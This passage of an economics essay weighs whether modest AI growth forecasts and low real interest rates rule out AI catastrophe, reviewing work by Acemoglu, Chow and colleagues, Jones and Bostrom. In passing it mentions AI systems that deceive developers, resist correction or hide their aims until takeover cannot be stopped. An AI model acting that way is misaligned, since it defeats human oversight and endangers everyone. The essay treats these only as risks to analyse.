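*Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes several routes to totalitarian rule. AI might give dictatorships an economic and military advantage that lets them conquer democracies. It might also help them spread their influence through persuasion and surveillance. Governments might also introduce surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, then gradually use it for other purposes.

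Conquest through economic strength would require large gains in output, so a modest forecast is good evidence against it in the near future. Surveillance requires much smaller gains. A police force may already have more camera footage than its officers could ever watch, and software that analyzed all of it would add little to national output.

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1 percent of the country's workers. Replacing them with obedient machines would hardly affect productivity, but it would remove an important obstacle to a coup. The machines would have to be far better than today's robots, so physical weak links limit this danger too.

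Power also depends on who receives the gains from AI, and GDP does not measure that. Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income even though he thinks it will add little to GDP.

Some ways of preventing misuse could make this problem worse. If governments let only a few trusted companies use the most advanced AI, fewer criminals would get hold of it, but those companies would become more powerful. For this reason the essay on Windows on Theory favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

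### Gradual displacement

Modest forecasts matter most for the danger that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Companies serve human interests partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could neglect its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do.

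People who had lost their jobs could still vote and own property, as pensioners do now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections may weaken too, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in another. Companies that no longer needed workers could, for example, use their wealth to lobby for laws that gave voters less say.

Gradual displacement cannot go very far while the economy still runs on human work. If AI affects about 5 percent of tasks over ten years, as Acemoglu forecast in 2024, governments will still depend heavily on working taxpayers in the mid-2030s. If machines take over 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, the historical rate in Jones and Tonetti's figures, people will still do half of today's human tasks after 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, they will do half after 17 years. Modest forecasts are therefore evidence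 that gradual displacement is not close, but they do not show that it will never happen.

However, the reassurance comes from the small share of tasks, not the small productivity gain. Suppose AI took over tasks that make up half of all costs but did them only 2 percent more cheaply. Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of 1 percent, not much above his own forecast, but an enormous number of people would lose their jobs. The gain probably wouldn't stay that small, because AI tends to get cheaper. But for anyone worried about displacement, labour's share of income is more useful to watch than TFP.

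Some of the process could also happen outside the workplace. People might keep their jobs but rely on AI to tell them what to read, whom to trust and how to vote. Slow productivity growth would be weak evidence against this.

### Harm that counts as output

A harmful activity can raise GDP, because GDP measures what buyers pay, not whether they are better off. Acemoglu roughly estimates this effect for harmful new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online.

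Acemoglu takes his figures from a study of students' use of TikTok and Instagram by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average across the two platforms, students wanted about $53 to give one up for a month while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid about $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many were apparently there only because their friends were. Acemoglu treats the $53 as revenue and the $19 as harm, so every dollar of revenue comes with about 36 cents of harm. If AI raised GDP by 2 percent through products like these, the loss of welfare would be

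2 × 19/53 = 0.72

or 0.72 percent. Acemoglu presents this as a highly speculative illustration, and he does not include it in his main estimate.

The calculation has attracted fair criticism. Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh good ones. Marginal Revolution's post on the draft makes a similar objection and suggests that people may use AI image generators because they enjoy them, not only because their friends do. The $53 is also the compensation students asked for, which could be much more than any company earns from them.

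These objections make the 0.72 percent figure hard to believe as a forecast, but they don't affect the point it illustrates, that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions. Cyberattacks are a less speculative example. When a company buys security software because of a new threat, statisticians count the purchase as investment, even though the company is only trying to be as safe as it was before.

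### Possible harms and likely harms

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because a harm that could happen without a boom may still be improbable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei grants some chance that those who doubt the risks are right, although he wants governments to act on the risks.

The sceptic is right that each danger needs its own evidence. Researchers could study whether AI makes biological attacks more likely by testing whether beginners with AI get further with harmless laboratory work than beginners without it. That experiment would not help them judge the risk of losing control of AI, which depends more on whether models deceive their developers or resist correction. Neither kind of evidence would show whether a government is likely to abuse surveillance.

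Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, regards extreme risks as being on the same spectrum as more ordinary harms from AI, but further along because the models involved are smarter. If so, a rise in ordinary harms should make us expect worse ones as models improve. This inference seems reasonable within hacking, since some of the skills needed to steal customer records would also help someone shut down a power grid. It is much less convincing across fields. The Japanese breaches are good evidence that AI helps people break into computers, but hardly any evidence that it could help an amateur grow a virus.

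## Interest rates as a test of both predictions

The dismissal argument needs a premise that ties catastrophe to a boom, and that premise fails for dangers that require little economic change. An argument from interest rates does not need this premise. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who expect to be much richer and people who expect to be dead have the same reason not to save. If many investors believed either, long-term interest rates would be high. Rates were low, which seemed to be evidence against both the boom and the catastrophe without requiring a productivity forecast.

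### Why either belief should raise rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. A bond that pays 5 percent a year while prices rise by 3 percent has a real rate of about 2 percent. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yearly return from buying such a bond and holding it to maturity, called its yield, measures the real rate fairly directly.

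Rates depend partly on how willing people are to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 2040 gains little by setting money aside for then, because an extra dollar will matter less to them than it does now. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct by 2040 gains nothing. In both cases people save less, and borrowers have to offer more to attract the savings that remain. With the risk of extinction written separately, the standard rule is approximately

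real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year. Aversion is how much they dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. At an aversion of 1, an extra dollar is worth 1 percent less to people each time their consumption rises by 1 percent.

With impatience at 1 percent, aversion at 1, growth at 2 percent and no extinction risk, the real rate is 1 + 0 + (1 × 2), or 3 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 3 percent raises it to 6 percent, because lenders want compensation for the chance that humanity dies out before they can spend the repayment. Without extinction risk, growth of 10 percent a year would give a rate of 11 percent, and explosive growth of 30 percent would give 31 percent.

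Share prices are a poorer guide, because hopes of a boom tend to raise them while fears of extinction, which would make every share worthless, tend to lower them. A boom might raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

### What low rates seemed to show

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4 percent, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Nobody sure of explosive growth or extinction would have bought it.

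Investors are never sure what AI will do, so Chow and colleagues built a model with probabilities. In the model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year. Without any prospect of such AI, the real interest rate in the model is 2.8 percent.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
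|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real interest rates had never risen above 5 percent in their data. They concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years and did not think it highly likely within 30 to 50. They also allowed that investors might be badly wrong, and explained how a reader who thought so could make money.

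The model gives almost the same interest rate whether AI is safe or deadly. Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from zero to 100 percent increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The interest rate can therefore be evidence against both predictions, but a high rate would not show which one investors expected.

Some sceptics have claimed more than the model supports. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent as "utterly at odds" with the development of AGI in the next 20 years. By the reasoning above, a one-year rate depends on what people expect over one year. One-year rates could still reflect expectations of later AI if people compete to build up wealth before it arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that whoever is wealthy when transformative AI arrives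 will control more of its labour. The resulting competition would raise one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. But this depends on households already planning for that competition. In the model of Chow and colleagues, even a 10 percent chance by 2043 adds only half a percentage point to the 30-year rate, so low rates cannot justify an estimate as low as 1 percent.

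### Whether rates follow expected growth

The argument works only if real rates respond to what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests this by comparing ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. For changes over time, the average increase was about 0.5 points per point of expected growth.

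Real rates rise with expected growth, as predicted, but the relationship is weak. Expected growth accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the level of real rates and a tenth or less of the variation in their changes. If the true aversion is 0.5 rather than 1, growth of 10 percent would put the real rate at 6 percent instead of 11, which would still be hard to miss. However, no country in such data has expected growth anywhere near 30 percent, so the most important part of the claim rests on theory.

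Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI kept inventing things that people badly wanted, such as treatments that added years to their lives, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich they became, in which case a boom would not raise rates. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but point out that the prospect of extinction would raise rates even then.

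The evidence on the fear of death is thinner. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both cases involve a risk to individuals rather than to everyone. The closest parallel is the fear of nuclear war, on which the authors' forum post and later draft contradict each other. The post says that people who feared a nuclear war saved less, whereas the draft says that most of the studies found the opposite.

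### What bonds do when a new model comes out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used bond movements around AI news to gauge investors' beliefs. In the July 2026 version, they track US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

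Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

Many other things move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years. Random dates rarely produced falls as large. The result is fairly secure for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, but for the longer window it is no longer statistically significant once they correct for having tested many bonds.

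They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later around each release. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. There was a clear fall in yields only around the 17. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to lower long-term rates, whereas Chow and colleagues would predict a rise if the news made people expect either a boom or extinction.

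Under the standard rule, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of extinction, or both. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the study, leaned towards this reading. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". But investors who thought AI unimportant would have had no reason to trade on the news, and Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take large effects seriously.

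The standard reading also requires implausibly large changes in investors' expectations. Each release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk. Investors could have lowered their estimate of the yearly risk by 2.9 points only if it started at least that high, and the 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 was too low for that.

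The difference between ordinary and inflation-linked bonds is evidence that a falling fear of extinction is not the only explanation. Both kinds of bond would become worthless if humanity died out, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, however, ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones.

Other economists have suggested ways in which yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth:

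- AI may shift income to people who own shares. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose by this, they will save more.
- The wealthy save a larger part of their income. If AI makes them richer, more money goes looking for safe investments.
- Faster growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* defends this view.

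The cost of insuring against an American default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the safer-debt explanation. The share-ownership explanation would also weaken the original argument, because a boom could then arrive without high rates beforehand. Chow and colleagues had already addressed the point about inequality in 2023. They argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so rates should rise even if only a minority expects to become extremely rich, and that growth of 30 percent could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. Their argument is reasonable for explosive growth but less so for a smaller boom.

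Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control but rise when they release models anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves. Until someone explains these movements, it is hard to say what we can infer about AI from any level of interest rates.

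### Higher rates and data centres

Real interest rates have risen since the argument first appeared. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thinks this rate rules out a widespread expectation of 30 percent growth any time soon, but he concedes that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

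The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only 3.5 percent even if AI outperformed people at most work. If bond traders agreed with these economists and were certain that such AI was coming, the real rate would still be only about one percentage point higher by the standard rule.

The interpretation of Halperin's figure depends on what it is compared with. It is almost exactly the 2.8 percent that the 2023 model gives when there is no chance of transformative AI, which suggests that investors expect nothing unusual. But it is also about 1.1 points higher than at the end of 2022, which is how much the same model adds for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the rise could mean that investors have begun to take that possibility seriously.

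Estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one point since 2020. The best study of the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch's "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (2026), finds no sign that news about AI caused it. Their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around 26 AI releases. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

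Three days may be too short because investors learn about AI from company earnings reports and from watching customers adopt it, as well as from new models. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their method would miss this. It would also miss most of the effect of building data centres. In his interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said that such borrowing was probably already raising rates. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an August article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) agrees that data centres push rates up but finds that weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

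Borrowing for data centres makes a rise in rates ambiguous. Rates could go up because companies need money for buildings and chips, even if the productivity gains turn out to be modest and nobody fears extinction. But this borrowing does not help explain why rates are as low as they are. If it accounts for half a point of the 2.75 percent, only 2.25 points remain for impatience, growth and risk together. That slightly strengthens the case that bond investors expect no explosion.

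Other investors seem to expect more. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argue that technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares the present with the 1990s and finds real rates lower than they should be if a lasting productivity boom is coming. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has modestly raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity, while Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

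### Whether traders would know

Chow and colleagues trust bond prices because investors lose money when they are wrong. They estimate that if real rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against long-term US government debt. They also give examples of investors working out facts that had not been made public. Shares of lithium producers rose sharply after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

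Those investors had to identify a fact that already existed, and they made their money quickly. A trader who foresees a boom in 2045 may have to wait many years for others to agree, and could lose heavily if rates fell first. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also say that more research is needed to test how well markets forecast over long periods, so their confidence in 30-year bonds goes beyond the evidence.

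A stock market fall in February 2026 suggests that investors pay attention to AI but don't have settled views on it. The market fell after a viral essay described a scenario in which AI wipes out jobs and consumer spending by 2028. Halperin took the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he also found the essay's economics unconvincing, and investors with well-informed opinions should not have needed to react to it.

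Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but Chow and colleagues argue that a trader could profit earlier, because rates would rise once other investors became afraid. A fund that bets against 20-year bonds would gain about 60 percent if rates rose by three percentage points. They accept that this fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors notice the danger. But they say that anyone who relies on that possibility must believe both that the takeover would be extremely sudden and that investors could not see it coming.

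The second belief is fairly plausible, since the dangers safety researchers describe include systems that hide their aims until it is too late to stop them. The bet could pay off in a slower catastrophe, but a trader who became rich in 2034 and died in 2035 would have only a year to enjoy the money. That incentive is much weaker than the one that makes prices accurate in ordinary markets.

Their other reply is that a person who expects extinction can profit without convincing anyone, by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens. They suggest that philanthropists could borrow this way to pay for work on AI safety. The advice is sound for someone with good credit, but most people cannot borrow at anything close to the government's rate, and they have to start repaying at once.

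Those who fear extinction may also own too little to move interest rates noticeably. Chow and colleagues describe prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. Suppose people with 1 percent of all wealth put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 50 percent, and everyone else puts it at zero. The weighted average is 0.5 percent, which would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the 30-year rate.

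### Risks too small to move a bond

Even if traders were perfectly informed and acted on what they knew, a substantial risk of extinction would barely raise the real interest rate on a 30-year bond, because the risk is spread over 30 years. A 10 percent chance of extinction over that period is about 0.35 percent a year, so the rule would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the real rate.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
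|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

In 2022 alone the 30-year real rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the response of central banks. Nobody could detect a change of a third of a point among movements that large. Yet a 10 percent risk is serious. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think extinction likely within 30 years, but they cannot show whether investors see a 10 percent risk or none. A danger that begins after 30 years would not affect these bonds at all.

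The rule also treats extinction as the only catastrophe. People who expect to survive a disaster save more rather than less, because they will want something to live on afterwards. Chow and colleagues note that economists generally expect such risks to lower real rates. Investors who feared that AI would help someone start a terrible pandemic might buy more government bonds, and the resulting low rates would look like a lack of worry.

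## How much risk a small economic gain would justify

Modest forecasts, like low interest rates, do not rule out a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts a modest forecast but still sees some risk of catastrophe has to decide whether the gain is worth the risk. A one percent gain can justify much less risk than a boom could, so a modest forecast may be an argument for more caution.

### The price of a boom

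Jones worked out this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He imagines that AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have gained, and Jones asks when they should stop.

Another year of AI brings growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life, v, as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as yearly consumption. The rule is to carry on as long as

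δ × v ≤ g

At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss is worth 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so people should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss rises to 12 percent, so they should never start.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra income. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in the first case. How soon that happens depends on the aversion to uneven consumption that also appears in the interest-rate rule. With an aversion of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With an aversion of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

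Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. If they survive, their consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of the usual 2. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting for this benefit and for two more generous versions of it.

| Aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
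| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs. The benefit of living longer has no such limit, and people can weigh extra years directly against the years they might lose. In his example, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

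Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, in which case all these limits are too high.

### The price of one percent

The same rule applies to small gains. Furman, in *Regulating AI*, puts estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth at 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. Dividing by six gives a tolerable extinction risk of 0.017 to 0.17 percent a year.

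A rough calculation in dollars gives a similar result. Suppose AI permanently raises American incomes by 1 percent, or about $900 a year per person. Over thirty years, without discounting, this is worth $27,000. If a life is worth $10 million, the gain would justify at most a 0.27 percent risk of death from AI for the average American, or about one in 370, because 0.27 percent of $10 million is also $27,000.

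This break-even risk is probably too high. Acemoglu expects the gain to build up over ten years, which removes about five years' worth of it. Discounting the full thirty years at 3 percent would reduce the $27,000 to about $18,000. The illustration also has everyone gaining equally. If most of the gain went to people who own capital, many workers would bear the risk and gain almost nothing.

The next table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth running for lasting rises in consumption of different sizes. It uses Jones's value of life and assumes that consumption would otherwise stay constant.

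| Lasting rise in consumption | Aversion of 1 | Aversion of 2 | Aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 7 percent | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Fourteenfold (a decade of explosive growth) | 30% | 13% | 7.7% |

People with different attitudes to risk could reasonably disagree about whether to gamble on explosive growth. SIEPR quotes Jones's concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take such gambles than the average person. For a gain of 1 percent, people would disagree very little, and even in the least cautious column the acceptable risk is only about one in 600. Poorer people might accept somewhat more risk, because extra income is worth more to them.

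Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable immediate extinction risk is 0.28 percent for growth of 30 percent a year and 0.11 percent for growth of 5 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints the first figure as 0.0028 percent.) The limit again falls as growth slows, but its level is hard to believe because their assumptions imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones's multiple is six and comes from values that policymakers use.

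### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, each person could pay $5,000 a year, which Jones gives as about 5 percent of GDP.

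This calculation does not depend on a growth forecast. If the risk is the same, a country where AI adds 1 percent to output has as much reason to pay for safety as one where it adds 50 percent. Jones also leaves out the value of future generations, so the figure reflects only what people alive today would pay to protect themselves.

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison is loose, because people could see Covid killing their neighbours, and Jones says there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

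The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do, so Jones adjusts for how well the spending works. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and a year's GDP would lower the risk only to 0.75 percent. He calculates that the best policy is spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

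These corrected results look far too high, even by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. In his equations, Jones appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If we count the full cost, his main case justifies no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

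The case for spending therefore depends on finding measures that work better than Jones assumes. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests a smaller budget of a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That would cost each American about $3,000 over ten years, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. With the effectiveness he assumes in his main case, it would lower the risk by less than half that much. But his assumption is a guess, and the first billions spent on a neglected problem may well achieve more than later ones.

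### Waiting to find out

Governments could also slow the adoption of AI until people know more about its dangers. Gans (2024) notes that economists usually worry about the opposite, that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out when slow adoption is best. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

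Waiting helps because if a technology is harmful, the harm will probably appear eventually. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Sectors where the harm would be smallest should adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

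Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster in this case because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

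Even 0.6 points is more than most modest forecasters expect. With an advantage of 0.1 points, the same equations give about 65 years, because the new technology stays barely better than the old one for decades and people lose little by waiting. In this model, both very small and very large gains are reasons to go slowly.

Firms would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on its use could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. Where that is impractical, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

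They assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If people learn mainly by using AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, early adoption in a few low-risk sectors makes sense.

### Weaker AI, longer lives and the cost of delay

A defender of the dismissal argument could reply that an AI too weak to cause a boom would also be less dangerous. Under Jones's rule, 0.1 percent growth with a 0.01 percent yearly risk is as acceptable as 10 percent growth with a 1 percent yearly risk. The reply succeeds if the risk shrinks at least as much as the benefit. Such a drop in risk is plausible for gradual displacement but much less so for hacking or engineered viruses.

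People also don't have to accept or reject AI as a whole. Much of the gain in a modest forecast comes from tools such as writing assistants, which firms could keep using even if developers stopped building more powerful systems. A company deciding whether to build the next system should compare the extra benefit and extra risk of that system.

Better health is the strongest reason to accept more risk. For someone with 40 years left to live, one additional month would justify a risk of about 0.2 percent, roughly the same risk that a 1 percent rise in income would justify. An additional year would justify a risk of about 2.4 percent. Either improvement might barely show up in GDP. Modest forecasts mostly leave out science, so they cannot rule out medical gains that matter more than the income.

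The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

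which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and he warns that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. The 97 percent also depends on an AI that can defeat ageing, so a person who expects AI to add 1 percent to output can hardly use it to justify the risk.

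Bostrom also counts delay as a serious harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and some of them might have lived to benefit. If safety research gradually lowers the risk, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research makes slow progress.

Under a modest forecast, postponing a 1 percent gain from AI by a year costs the average American about $900. That is worth paying if the delay lowers their risk of death by at least 0.009 percentage points, or about one in 11,000. Someone who expects little from AI therefore cannot also object that a pause would be very costly, unless they expect large benefits that GDP does not measure.

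### A probability from somewhere else

All these calculations take the probability of catastrophe as an input, so they cannot estimate it. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in his first paper "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include harms short of extinction.

Surveys are weak evidence, but they give an idea of the range. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. That is roughly 20 to 40 times the 0.27 percent risk at which a 1 percent rise in income breaks even. However, the researchers were not estimating the danger from the limited AI that Acemoglu's forecast describes. A sceptic who puts that danger at 0.01 percent could accept it for a 1 percent gain without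 contradiction, but would have to defend that estimate with more than the growth forecast.
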